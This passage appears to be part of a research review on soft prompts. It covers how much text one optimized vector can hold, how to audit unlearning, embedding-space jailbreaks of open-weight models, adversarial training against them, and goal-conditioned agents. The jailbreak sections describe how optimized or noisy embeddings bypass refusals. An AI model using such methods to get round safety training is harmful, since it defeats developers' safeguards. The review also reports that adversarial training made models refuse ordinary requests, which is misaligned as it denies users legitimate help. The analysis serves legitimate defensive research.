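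Without any knowledge of language, specifying 1,568 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 would take about 26,600 bits. By a rough estimate, the vector supplied less than a fifth of that, and the model's ability to predict English accounts for the rest. This doesn't suggest that the model had memorized the novels, because it did just as well on fan fiction that wasn't in its training data. A crammed vector therefore relies heavily on the model's general ability to predict language, but it can supply everything specific to the text.

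By these numbers, a short answer about an invented writer takes up a small part of what one vector can hold, which also explains why the vector counts on TOFU were so uninformative. An attacker who needs three vectors has probably run out of optimization steps. Nordby's conditional distance also counts vectors, so it has the same problem if the behaviour is reciting one known text.

Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. In Llama 3.2 1B, one vector held 512 tokens and 16 held 7,168. Kuratov and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 128 vectors would be enough for Llama 3.1 8B to store *The Hobbit*. If so, the longest soft prompts in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with 256 vectors, might hold a couple of textbooks, and the argument that a soft prompt is too small to contain a skill doesn't apply to them. It still applies to their two-vector prompts, which could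 hold only a few pages of advice and yet recovered half of the gain in mathematics.

Even if input vectors can hold a textbook, the model may not be able to learn from it. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, independently found the cramming effect. With one vector per text, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 passages they tried, which came from a recent blog post and a Spanish-language university website. The longer passages averaged between 210 and 240 tokens. But without retraining the model, they couldn't get it to do anything with a stored passage except recite it.

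### Producing the whole text in one step

A model that reproduces a text token by token can also use the words it has already produced. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, prevented this by having the model predict every token in a single pass, without seeing any of the text. The input was made of two trained vectors, e and m, arranged as e, m, m, m and so on, with one position for each token of the text.

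Llama 3.1 8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of natural text and 512 tokens of random words this way, again at 99 percent accuracy. Both vectors were necessary. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, repeating a single vector gave only 45 percent accuracy on two-token texts, while the best arrangement of two vectors reproduced 256 tokens almost perfectly.

The researchers also tried texts that each model had written itself, which should be the most familiar to it. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the limit was again 724 tokens. As with the fan fiction, familiarity with the text made no visible difference to what the vectors could make the model produce.

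### Reciting without help

Most of these accuracy figures come from a lenient test in which the model always sees the correct preceding tokens. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, so a single early mistake can lead it to a different text. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, repeated the 1,568-token experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and found 99.96 percent accuracy with the correct preceding tokens and about 40 percent in free generation.

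Results differed sharply between texts. The standard deviation around the average was 48.6 percentage points, almost exactly what one would get if the model recited each text either perfectly or not at all. In other runs with the same model, free generation got only about 1 percent of the tokens right. The few remaining errors fell mainly on the first two tokens, probably because the model has almost no text to go on at that point, and all the later tokens were then wrong as well.

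To avoid this, Tarasov and colleagues build up the text gradually. They optimize the vector until the model predicts the first token correctly, then add the second token and keep optimizing the same vector until the model predicts both correctly. They keep adding tokens until the model can no longer get every token right within a fixed number of steps. With this method, one vector held 1,438 tokens on average, and the paper reports 100 percent accuracy in free generation in its main results.

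An appendix corrects that figure. When the researchers let the models generate freely, Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Pythia 1.4B got only 68 to 70 percent of the tokens right. Training had stopped as soon as the correct token scored higher than the runner-up, even if only slightly. The software adds numbers in a slightly different order when the text length changes, and the resulting rounding differences reversed some close decisions. Running the generation with the same calculation as in training recovered most of the lost tokens.

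Requiring the correct token to outscore every other token by a set margin also made the vectors more robust. With a margin of 1 and extra weight on the tokens that fell short of it, Llama 3.1 8B recited every text perfectly, but the average length fell to 700 tokens. That is the safest figure for how much text one vector can make this model recite. It is less than half the main reported figure, but still far more than an answer about a fictional writer requires.

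How much text a vector can hold depends partly on the model that reads it. Tarasov and colleagues cut the 36-layer Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained what was left. One vector held 119 tokens with a single layer, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 in the full model. A crammed vector is a little like a compressed file, which determines what text comes out, although how much text a file of a given size can hold depends on the program that unpacks it.

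### What a crammed vector does to the model's other abilities

If a vector contained a text the way a written prompt does, the model should be able to work with that text. Tarasov and colleagues tested this with HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They crammed the opening of each item into a vector and put that vector before the same opening in ordinary text, so the model still had everything it needed to answer.

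Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 61.9 to 40.8 percent on HellaSwag and from 63.5 to 43.3 percent on ARC-Easy, where guessing would give 25 percent. Two smaller models also lost accuracy on both tests. These figures include only vectors that reproduced the opening exactly when given the correct preceding tokens, so imperfect storage can't explain the drop. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the model had to write out its answer, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. A random vector made little difference on MMLU. Neither vector was a token embedding, so being off-manifold in the weak sense wasn't enough to cause the damage.

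The researchers then looked for the layers where the damage occurs. The vector receives 20 to 60 percent of all attention in some intermediate layers, making them the obvious candidates. The researchers tested them with attention knockout, which prevents the other positions from attending to the vector in chosen layers and leaves the rest of the calculation alone. If a layer's use of the vector causes the damage, blocking attention to the vector in that layer should restore the lost accuracy.

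Blocking the late layers with the most attention, one at a time, changed almost nothing. Blocking one of the earliest layers sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the text but left HellaSwag accuracy the same or slightly better. Blocking several layers together gave the clearest result. When the blocking started at the first layer and moved up, accuracy returned to normal after only the first several layers, while the model progressively lost the stored text. When it started at the last layer and moved down, accuracy stayed low until the blocking reached the early layers.

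So the early layers both read the stored text and cause the loss of ability, and the heavy attention in later layers is mostly a side effect. The same pattern appeared in Pythia 1.4B and SmolLM2 1.7B. Blocking an existing vector in some layers is therefore unlikely to remove the damage without also preventing the recitation. The present training loss rewards only exact reproduction, and whether a different loss could separate the two effects is an open question.

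### Many vectors for one text

A single text also has many crammed vectors, and these can have very little in common. Tarasov and colleagues started from the same vector and optimized it for the same text with different step sizes. Several of the resulting vectors reproduced the text perfectly, with information gains that differed by only 1 or 2 percent. Yet in Llama 3.1 8B, these vectors were about 1.5 times as far from each other as from their common starting point. The directions in which they had moved had an average cosine of 0.18, and in the other three models the average was between 0.04 and 0.24.

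This counts against any attempt to read the content from the vector's direction. The way the vectors change during optimization also suggests that they depend more on the exact tokens than on the meaning. In one example, the researchers put the second part of a passage into lower case, which hardly changes its meaning. The vector's path during optimization diverged from the original path as soon as the altered part began.

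The one-step vectors look somewhat more orderly. Mezentsev and Oseledets found that the model still reproduced a text along a gently curved path between different solutions for it, but not along the straight line between them. They also found that vectors for different continuations of the same passage were closer together than vectors for equally similar texts from different passages, so the vectors seem to contain something about the context as well as the words. Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) add in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* that paraphrases of a sentence tend to have similar m vectors, though they judge this mainly from two-dimensional plots for one small model.

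None of this helps an auditor determine where an answer came from. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the vectors for a model trained on TOFU from those for a model that was not. The classifier could fit its training examples, but its results on the unlearned models were inconclusive.

### Which audits the objection reaches

Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks with optimized vectors can't reliably audit unlearning, and they name Schwinn and colleagues' method as one they built on. But Chen and colleagues used the whole answer as the optimization target, while Schwinn and colleagues used only an opening that left the answer out.

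An attack that targets the whole answer can work whether or not that answer is true. If an auditor had entered "Edmund Grey" instead of "Sirius Black" as the name of Harry Potter's godfather, the model would very probably have produced "Edmund Grey". If the attack targets only the opening words of the answer, a correct name after them must come from the model or from luck.

Some correct answers could be luck, because Schwinn and colleagues allowed a hundred or more attempts per question. A hundred attempts can raise the chance of a lucky hit by a factor of a hundred at most. Luck could therefore explain a correct guess among a few common first names, but not a name that a model without the knowledge would produce once in a million attempts, because a hundred attempts would still give it only a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing.

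The objection of Chen and colleagues is therefore decisive against any audit that optimizes toward the answer itself, but it doesn't apply to audits that optimize only toward the opening words of a response. Attacks that search for a text prompt often force only those first words, and Chen and colleagues come close to making this distinction when they write that it is unclear whether this would be enough to produce specific unlearned passages. Schwinn and colleagues had already recovered some of the unlearned facts with the vector equivalent of this attack.

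Some attacks fall between these two cases because they use part of the answer as the target. Suppose an auditor optimizes a vector on the first half of a deleted paragraph, and the model then continues with the second half. The loss never included the second half, so the vector can't have stored it directly. But a good model can guess a fair amount of the second half from the first, and the auditor would have to find out how much before attributing the continuation to memory.

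### Choosing a control

Which control an auditor needs depends on what the loss contained. If it contained the full text, a quick first check is to try to force the model to output a random string with at least as many bits under that model as the text, using the same number of vectors and steps. If this works, forcing the text is not evidence that the model memorized it. If it fails, the result is still ambiguous, because ordinary language is easier to force than random words even when the model wasn't trained on it. Kuratov and colleagues could store twice as many tokens of unseen fan fiction as of random words.

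To tell whether the text comes from the vector or the model, the auditor needs a similar model that was never trained on that text. Chen and colleagues had one for TOFU, but for real books it would mean training another model from scratch without them, which few auditors can afford. A cheaper substitute is a set of new texts of the same kind and difficulty, written after the model's training ended. If the supposedly forgotten text is as hard to force from the model as the new ones, the attack has found no evidence that the model retains it.

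Effort is better measured by the number of optimization steps than by the number of vectors. Tarasov and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to add a token rises with its surprisal, a measure of how improbable the token is under the model, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.59 in four models. An answer the model partly retains should have lower surprisal than one it never learned, and so take fewer steps. An auditor could measure surprisal directly, without an attack, but unlearning may have made an answer improbable without removing it. If the true answer consistently took fewer steps to force than a false answer that was equally improbable beforehand, the model would probably still contain some trace of the true one.

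Held-out questions are the natural control when one soft prompt is used for many questions. The auditor optimizes the soft prompt on some questions and tests it on the rest, whose answers never entered the loss. The two sets must not share facts. If half the questions about an invented writer are used for training, the soft prompt can encode the writer's nationality and genre, which helps the model answer the other half. Holding out every question about certain writers would be safer. Even then, the soft prompt may carry general hints, such as the usual form of an answer, so the auditor still needs to compare the score with that of a model that never saw the facts.

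For Schwinn and colleagues' attack on TOFU, that model could be Chen and colleagues' version of Llama 2 that had never trained on the benchmark. If its answers also scored about 0.5, the rise Schwinn and colleagues saw in unlearned models would reflect better-formed guesses and repeated attempts. If they scored well below that, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much the unlearning had failed to remove.

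## Embedding-space jailbreaks of open-weight models and why they work

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Anyone who can set the input vectors directly can search for jailbreaks by gradient descent instead of looking for a clever wording. Schwinn and colleagues did this in the 2024 paper where they also attacked unlearned knowledge, and later papers compare other methods with their attack.

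### Optimized vectors after the request

The attack places trained vectors v after a request x and optimizes them to make the opening words y of a compliant answer more likely. An individual attack fits separate vectors to each request by minimizing

L(x, v) = −log Pr(y | x, v).

A universal attack minimizes the average of this loss over many requests, so the same vectors have to work for all of them. In both cases, as in the unlearning experiments, the loss covers only the opening of the response, so the model has to generate the rest.

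Schwinn and colleagues tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on a standard set of harmful requests. Individual attacks succeeded on at least 99.4 percent of requests for every model, where success means that any answer produced during the optimization avoided the usual refusal phrases. Llama 2's rate was 100 percent by this measure, but 68.5 percent when counting only the answer given when the model first produced the target opening. A good part of the higher rate therefore came from having many attempts.

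Universal attacks also worked on new requests. When the researchers optimized the vectors on half of the requests and tested them on the other half, nearly every unseen request eventually got an answer without a refusal phrase. The final vectors did worse than earlier ones, so the attack seems to overfit if it runs too long.

The researchers also compared a universal attack with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. They optimized the attack on a quarter of the requests, fine-tuned Llama 2 on a separate collection of harmful conversations, and tested both on the remaining requests. Fine-tuning succeeded on 88.8 percent of these, and the attack on up to 93.6 percent. The attack also used a quarter of the memory and needed no examples of harmful answers. But the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning is weaker, because the difference in success rates amounts to about 19 requests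 and the researchers tested only one fine-tuning setup.

All these figures count an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals, so nonsense counts as a success. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, ran the same kind of attack on four models and had two other language models judge the answers. On Llama 3.2 3B, 82.7 percent of answers contained no refusal phrase, but both judges rated only 18.1 percent harmful. The phrase test can also miss harmful answers, because one that ends with a warning may contain a listed phrase. On Llama 2, 40.6 percent of answers contained no refusal phrase, while both judges rated 49.2 percent harmful.

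The 2024 success rates therefore measure how often the model stopped refusing, not how often it did what the request asked. Schwinn and colleagues found that the answers were fluent, with lower perplexity under attack than without it, and that a toxicity classifier gave them higher scores on three of the four models. They did not check whether the answers were correct.

### Changing the request's own embeddings

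Schwinn and colleagues left the embeddings of the request alone because they expected changes there to degrade the answers. Li and colleagues changed exactly those embeddings and added no vectors. Their loss is

−log Pr(y | X) + λ‖X − R‖²,

where R holds the request's original embeddings, X the altered ones, and λ sets the penalty for moving away. Khashabi and colleagues used a loss of the same form to produce wayward prompts. Here the text that the projection has to preserve is the request itself.

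On all four models, projecting the altered embeddings to their nearest tokens returned the original request exactly. The recovered text therefore gave the topic but no sign that the model would now comply. Both judges rated as harmful 72 to 79 percent of the answers on AdvBench, the set Schwinn and colleagues had used, and 38 to 50 percent of those on HarmBench, a second set.

Both judges rated 63.6 percent of all the answers harmful, and they disagreed about another 13.9 percent. A further 3.4 percent were plain refusals. The remaining 19.0 percent contained no refusal phrase but were harmless, for example because the model repeated one word, turned the request into a screenplay, or put innocent content under a compliant heading. Li and colleagues conclude that about four fifths of the answers stayed on topic. This figure includes the refusals, which is reasonable because a model has to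 recognize a request to refuse it.

Li and colleagues' attack beat three others, including Schwinn and colleagues' attack, on every model and both benchmarks, but it could retry a failed request up to three times, while the others had one attempt. After the first attempt, it scored lower than Schwinn and colleagues' attack in six of the eight comparisons, measured by refusal phrases. Li and colleagues do not report the judges' ratings after each attempt, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the retries.

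They also present the unchanged text as a way to avoid detection. This advantage seems small, because the text is still an openly harmful request that a filter could block. The result is more useful for understanding why these attacks work, because it shows that an attack can succeed even when every vector stays within the region of its original token. Khashabi and colleagues' argument about regions implies that a model need not behave the same way elsewhere in that region as it does at the token itself.

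### Random noise

Embedding-space jailbreaks may not require optimization. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the embeddings of a request, let the model answer, and repeated this with fresh noise. They tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and every model gave at least one unsafe answer to each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench.

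This sounds more dramatic than it is, because one unsafe answer is enough for a request to count as broken. The fair comparison is with the unmodified request, repeated equally often:

| Model | Broken without noise, 20 runs (%) | Broken with noise, 20 runs (%) | Average runs to first unsafe answer, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 100 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13 | 93 | 9.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 100 | 1.7 |
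| GLM-4 9B | 56 | 100 | 1.4 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 100 | 1.6 |

Without noise, the average is already 48 percent, and SmolLM3 and Mistral answered almost every request unsafely at least once, so their results show almost nothing about the effect of noise. The claim of 100 percent on all six models also depends on extra runs for Qwen2.5, where seven requests produced no unsafe answer in the first 20 runs and the run count for one reached 160. With 20 runs for every model, the average with noise would be 98.8 percent.

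Dubey and colleagues also chose the noise level separately for each model, trying several on a sample of harmful requests and keeping the one that produced the most unsafe answers. They counted an answer as unsafe even if it contained only part of what the request asked for. Some of the requests are also borderline. Of the eight cases the paper lists in which only noise succeeded, seven are requests for personalized medical or investment advice.

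Neither the tuning of one noise level nor a lenient definition of "unsafe" is likely to explain the result for the models that normally refuse. Suppose every request to Llama 3.1 had the same chance of an unsafe answer on each run. Breaking 8 percent of requests in 20 runs would then imply a chance of about 0.4 percent per run, since 1 − 0.996²⁰ ≈ 0.08. With noise, the first unsafe answer came after 1.8 runs on average, which implies a chance of more than half. These numbers are rough because requests differ in difficulty, but they differ by more than a hundredfold.

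The comparison with other attacks is less convincing. Dubey and colleagues report an average of 81 percent for Schwinn and colleagues' attack, also with 20 runs. But that attack produces only one set of vectors per request, and the 20 answers were usually all of the same kind, whereas noise produces 20 different inputs. Testing whether random vectors do better than optimized ones would require 20 different optimized sets per request.

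The model still understood the request, even though the noise was 6 to 240 percent as long as the original embeddings. Dubey and colleagues call it remarkable that the meaning survived. Geometry offers part of an explanation. Random noise is almost perpendicular to any given embedding, so adding noise twice as long as the embedding gives a vector √5 times as long, whose cosine with the embedding is 1/√5, or about 0.45. That is far above the 0.09 or so that chance might produce, so the original token would usually remain the nearest one.

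Li and colleagues infer from the unchanged projection that their changes were small. By this calculation, though, random changes twice as long as the embeddings would usually leave the projection unchanged too, so it isn't a sensitive test of size. Their changes may well be small anyway, because their penalty limits the distance.

### Why the refusals fail

Some universal attacks may work because the optimizer finds a hidden instruction, but refusals can evidently fail without one. Such an instruction would mean something like "comply with the request", though no text expresses it as effectively. This would explain why universal attacks work on requests that weren't used to train them. But if refusals failed only because of hidden instructions, random vectors would almost never work, because an instruction that takes an optimizer to find is unlikely to turn up by chance within two tries.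 The results on Llama 3.1, Phi-4-mini and GLM-4 contradict this prediction.

Another possibility is that refusal training covers only inputs near text. Developers train a model to refuse text requests, which doesn't determine how it responds to vectors between token embeddings. Its understanding of the topic may hold up better because it comes from far more training data. If so, changes to the embeddings should weaken refusals while leaving the topic intact, largely regardless of their direction. Training the model to refuse altered embeddings should also restore some of the lost refusals.

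A third explanation is repetition. A model that samples its answers has some chance of complying with any request, so an attacker who tries often enough will eventually succeed. If this explanation is right, unmodified requests should succeed about as often as altered ones over the same number of runs. They do on SmolLM3 and Mistral, and repetition also explains part of the perfect score that Schwinn and colleagues' attack achieved on Llama 2. But it can't explain why adding noise raised the share of requests that succeeded on Llama 3.1 from 8 to 100 percent.

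The evidence therefore favours gaps in refusal training as the main reason these attacks work on models that normally refuse, with repetition making the gaps easier to hit. If so, an optimizer would find a gap more efficiently than noise does. Dubey and colleagues found that unsafe answers became more common as noise increased, then less common past a peak. At high noise levels, many answers were nonsense, endless repetition or text in an unrelated language. This pattern is consistent with moderate noise disrupting refusal and stronger noise disrupting everything else as well.

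Refusals seem to hold near the texts used in refusal training, rather than near text in general, since people had found jailbreaks in plain language long before anyone added noise to embeddings. Changing the vectors and changing the wording are two ways of moving away from those texts. An experiment could test this by comparing noise with random misspellings or paraphrases over the same number of runs. If the misspellings or paraphrases broke as many requests, using vectors outside the vocabulary would have no special effect.

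The hidden-instruction explanation could be tested too. Ramati and colleagues, Kongsomjit and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues have methods for putting soft prompts into words. If they consistently turned universal attack vectors into some form of permission to answer, and the recovered text worked as a written prompt, it would be reasonable to call the vectors instructions.

### Training on altered embeddings

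If gaps in training are the problem, developers can try to fill them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, do this with continuous adversarial training. Each training step has two parts. With the weights fixed, the method first looks for the change δ to a harmful request's embeddings R that makes a harmful answer h most likely:

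δ* = argmax log Pr(h | R + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i.

The limit ε was between 5 and 10 percent of the average length of a token embedding. The method then adjusts the weights to reduce

−log Pr(s | R + δ*) + log Pr(h | R + δ*) − log Pr(b | a).

Here s is a refusal, a is an ordinary question, and b is its answer. The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely at the worst point the attack could find. The last term is there to keep the model useful, because the model could otherwise lower its loss by refusing everything. A variant drops the ordinary conversations and instead penalizes the model for departing too far from its original behaviour.

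The training uses only altered embeddings but is meant to protect against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested three of these on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts by selection and mutation, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. The attacks' average success rate fell considerably on every model, although PAIR remained effective on Phi-3-mini and Mistral. None of the three attacks succeeded on Phi-3-mini trained with the variant, but the test used just 40 requests.

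An ablation on Gemma, a small Google model, suggests that the altered embeddings are responsible for the improvement. The same fine-tuning without them made the model no more robust. The improvement must therefore depend on training the model to refuse at points that text doesn't reach, as one would expect if refusals had failed there for lack of training.

By the researchers' count, the method also needs at least 299 times less computation than earlier adversarial training, which had to search for a text attack during training. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies only about four data points, all of them versions of Gemma.

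The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands. When Xhonneux and colleagues chatted with their models, the models tended to refuse commands in that style but answer the same requests when phrased as polite questions. This happened with both harmful and harmless requests. So the training had extended refusals to the vectors around each training request, but not reliably to other ways of asking for the same thing. A polite question can be further from the training requests than any change within the limit ε.

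### Measured costs and the theory

Fu and Wang (2026) run a broader test in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, with 100 requests, six models and six text attacks. The table shows the results for GCG and the "win rate", a measure of general usefulness. The win rate is the share of ordinary tasks on which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length.

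| Model | GCG success before (%) | GCG success after (%) | Win rate before (%) | Win rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

The protection is substantial but incomplete. PAIR still succeeded between 4 and 15 percent of the time, and BEAST, a faster search for added tokens, between 4 and 21 percent. These are averages over five tries per request, so the trained models would probably look worse by the standard of Dubey and colleagues, where one unsafe answer is enough.

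The losses in usefulness are much larger than those Xhonneux and colleagues saw on standard exams. The two papers used different training settings, but the type of test probably matters too. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that people usually run such exams without chat formatting, and that a model that refuses far too much in conversation can still score well on them.

Fu and Wang also try to explain why changing embeddings protects against attacks made of tokens. They study a simplified transformer that sees N worked examples of a regression problem and has to predict the answer to a new one. An attacker can shift the last M examples by up to ρ each. If training has allowed changes of up to ε in the embeddings, the error under attack is at most of the order of

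(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε makes the denominator larger and so lowers the bound. For example, if all the singular values are 1, raising ε from 1 to 2 divides this term by 8.5, because the denominator goes from 2 to 17.

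This shows how protection in the embedding space can carry over to the inputs, but it falls far short of explaining the results on language models. The proof covers transformers with linear attention that solve regression problems, and it analyses an easier training objective that is an upper bound on the real one. Lowering that bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. Training with a different ε may also change the embedding matrix, and therefore the singular values that the example held fixed. The effect is also tiny when ε is small. If the smallest singular value is 1, the ε of 0.05 used in Fu and Wang's experiments would increase the denominator by less than a thousandth of a percent. The scales of the two settings may differ, but the formula gives no reason to expect a large benefit from a small ε.

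The bound suggests avoiding very large or very small singular values, so Fu and Wang add a penalty for differences between them. On Vicuna, the win rate after training rose from 36.7 to 65.1 percent, while GCG success rose from 12.6 to 16.4 percent. But on Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from 45.7 to 29.7 percent. Their version also put a fifth as much weight on the adversarial part of the loss, which alone could leave a model more useful. Changing the strength of the penalty had no clear effect on robustness or usefulness. The experiments give the theory little support, although they do confirm that the original training method makes models more robust but less useful.

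### Whether the attacks matter to anyone with the weights

Embedding-space jailbreaks require access that attackers could use in simpler ways, which is the obvious objection to studying them. Anyone who can feed vectors to a model can also fine-tune it, and fine-tuning removes refusals permanently. In the comparison by Dubey and colleagues, methods that switch off the parts of the network involved in refusing succeeded on over 90 percent of requests on average. Embedding-space attacks don't work at all against a model offered only through a text box. They make open-weight models somewhat easier to misuse but hardly make anything new possible.

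The better argument for studying embedding-space attacks is that they may predict how well a model resists text attacks. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, 2025) tested this on 33 models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. For each of 300 harmful requests, they ran six text attacks that together produced 727 candidate prompts, and counted the attacks as successful if any prompt worked. The text attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end graphics card, while an embedding-space attack took about 5 seconds.

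They compared this attack with two tests that need even less compute. One sends the harmful request unchanged. The other, prefilling, writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Results from embedding-space attacks and prefilling had a closer linear relationship with the success of the full set of text attacks than results from the unchanged request did, so they are more useful for estimating how vulnerable a model is.

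However, the plain request was the best test for ranking models by robustness, as long as there were at least 50 requests. Across model families, its rank correlation with the full set was 0.94, against 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. Robust models rarely comply with a plain request, so many of them score exactly zero and can't be ranked unless there are enough requests to reveal the small differences between them. Beyer and colleagues expect the number needed to grow as models become more robust, which would make embedding-space attacks more valuable for ranking.

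The fact that a model's response to a plain request predicts so much about its resistance to six attacks also fits the explanation that training leaves gaps. This pattern would appear if models differed in how widely their refusals hold, but there would be little reason to expect it if each attack relied on its own trick. However, models from more careful developers may instead be better protected in several separate ways.

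A developer who uses continuous adversarial training should be cautious with this shortcut. The training directly lowers the success of embedding-space attacks, so a good score on them may partly reflect training on the same kind of attack. Such a score could mislead because a model can learn to resist altered embeddings and still answer harmful requests that begin politely, as Xhonneux and colleagues' models did. Evaluations of such models should include rephrased requests and some of the slower text attacks.

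## When an optimized vector may be called a goal

If a universal jailbreak vector were a hidden instruction, we might naturally say it gives the model a goal, such as complying with every request. Whether that is right depends on what it takes for an input to state a goal, which is easiest to see in agents that engineers build to receive goals.

A goal-conditioned policy is a rule π(a | s, g) that gives the probability of taking action a in situation s when the goal is g. Suppose g is a place in a maze. During training, the agent earns a reward for reaching whichever g it is given, so it learns to use g to decide where to go.

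For such an agent, an input g denotes an outcome G if two conditions hold. Training must pair g with G, as it pairs a maze coordinate with a place. The agent must also bring about G when given g, as far as it can, from different starting points and by different routes. G can also be a reward function, which grades every outcome instead of picking out one. Training pairs no outcome with an input it never used, so any claim about what that input denotes has to rest on behaviour alone.

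When an optimizer finds a vector that makes a system do well on a task, this establishes only the system's score on the inputs used. Good results on fresh inputs of the same kind extend the claim only to inputs of that kind. Neither result shows that the vector states the task as the system's goal, because several different goals could produce the same score, and so could an input that states no goal.

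### A goal outside the grid

A hypothetical agent moves on a five-by-five grid whose cells have coordinates from 0 to 4. Its goal input is a cell (x, y). At each step it compares the east–west gap to its goal with the north–south gap and moves one cell along the axis with the larger gap, choosing east–west when they are equal. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. It was trained only with the 25 valid cells as goals, and it reaches all of them.

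Suppose someone optimizes the goal input to make the agent finish on the east edge, without restricting the input to the grid. The search returns (40, −3). From any cell, the east–west gap is at least 36 and the north–south gap is at most 7. The agent therefore walks east until it hits the wall, keeps trying to go east, and never leaves its row.

The equivalent of nearest-token projection is to replace (40, −3) with the nearest valid goal, which is (4, 0), the south-east corner. These are the cells where the agent ends up with each input:

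| Grid | Start | Final cell, given (40, −3) | Final cell, given (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 columns, 5 rows | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 5 columns, 5 rows | (1, 3) | (4, 3) | (4, 0) |
| 50 columns, 5 rows | (1, 3) | (38, 0) | (4, 0) |

The projection fits starts in the bottom row, but a start in another row shows that it is wrong and suggests "reach the east edge" as a better reading. That reading works for every start on the original grid, but on the wide one the agent stops 11 columns short of the edge. As the agent approaches column 40, the north–south gap becomes larger than the east–west gap, so it pushes against the south wall. The agent also doesn't get as close as it can to (40, −3), because (40, 0) is closer than where it stops.

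We can predict all of this from the rule for choosing moves, but not from any of the proposed goals. The input (40, −3) has a definite effect on the agent but does not denote any of these outcomes.

### Agents with a learned space of goals

Some real agents take goal inputs that look much more like soft prompts, since they are vectors of numbers with no obvious meaning. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) introduced an influential design, the forward-backward representation. The agent explores its environment or studies recorded experience without any reward, and learns a family of policies, one for each vector z. When someone later specifies a reward, a formula turns it into the vector whose policy should earn the most reward.

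The design relies on a quantity called the successor measure. Let M(s′ | s, a) be the expected number of future visits to situation s′ if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, with later visits counting for less. The expected total reward is then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s′ | s, a) r(s′),

where r(s′) is the reward in s′ and the sum runs over all situations. The agent trains two networks, F and B, so that

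M(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the data. Substituting this into the first formula gives Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of B(s)r(s) over the data. The policy for z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If z is z_r, this is the action with the highest estimated total reward. For a reward that is positive in only one situation, z_r is just B of that situation, multiplied by a constant, so places are a special case.

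These vectors meet the first condition for denoting something. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* that agents of this type represent each situation by a list of features φ(s), and that training makes the policy for z approximately optimal for the reward φ(s) · z. (In the forward-backward design, φ is B after a fixed linear transformation.) If the two features were speed and height, for example, z = (1, −1) would denote a reward for moving fast and staying low. We can compute φ(s) · z for a range of situations and see which ones receive the highest reward, but no comparable formula exists for a soft prompt.

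The second condition, that the agent behaves accordingly, holds less reliably. Touati and Ollivier prove that the policies are optimal for any reward if training is perfect. Perfect training requires an exact representation, and *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that this needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of situation and action. The five-by-five grid with four moves would need 100, and a robot with continuous positions would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, there are always rewards for which the predicted values are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. The formula still returns a vector for these rewards, much as nearest-token projection always returns a token.

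Zheng and colleagues also check whether vectors for equivalent rewards lead to the same F, as they should. For example, doubling a reward and adding 3 to it doesn't change which behaviour is best. In simple test environments, the original method could have difficulty converging to a representation with this property. A variant that learns from one fixed policy had errors about 100,000 times smaller and performed 24 percent better on new tasks, on average.

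Even with good training, a vector denotes something only within the range that training covered. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) states this condition explicitly. The agent trains on vectors drawn evenly from a sphere, and the guarantee of an optimal policy applies to vectors from that distribution. Restricting the vectors to a sphere loses little generality, because making a vector longer only multiplies its reward by a constant.

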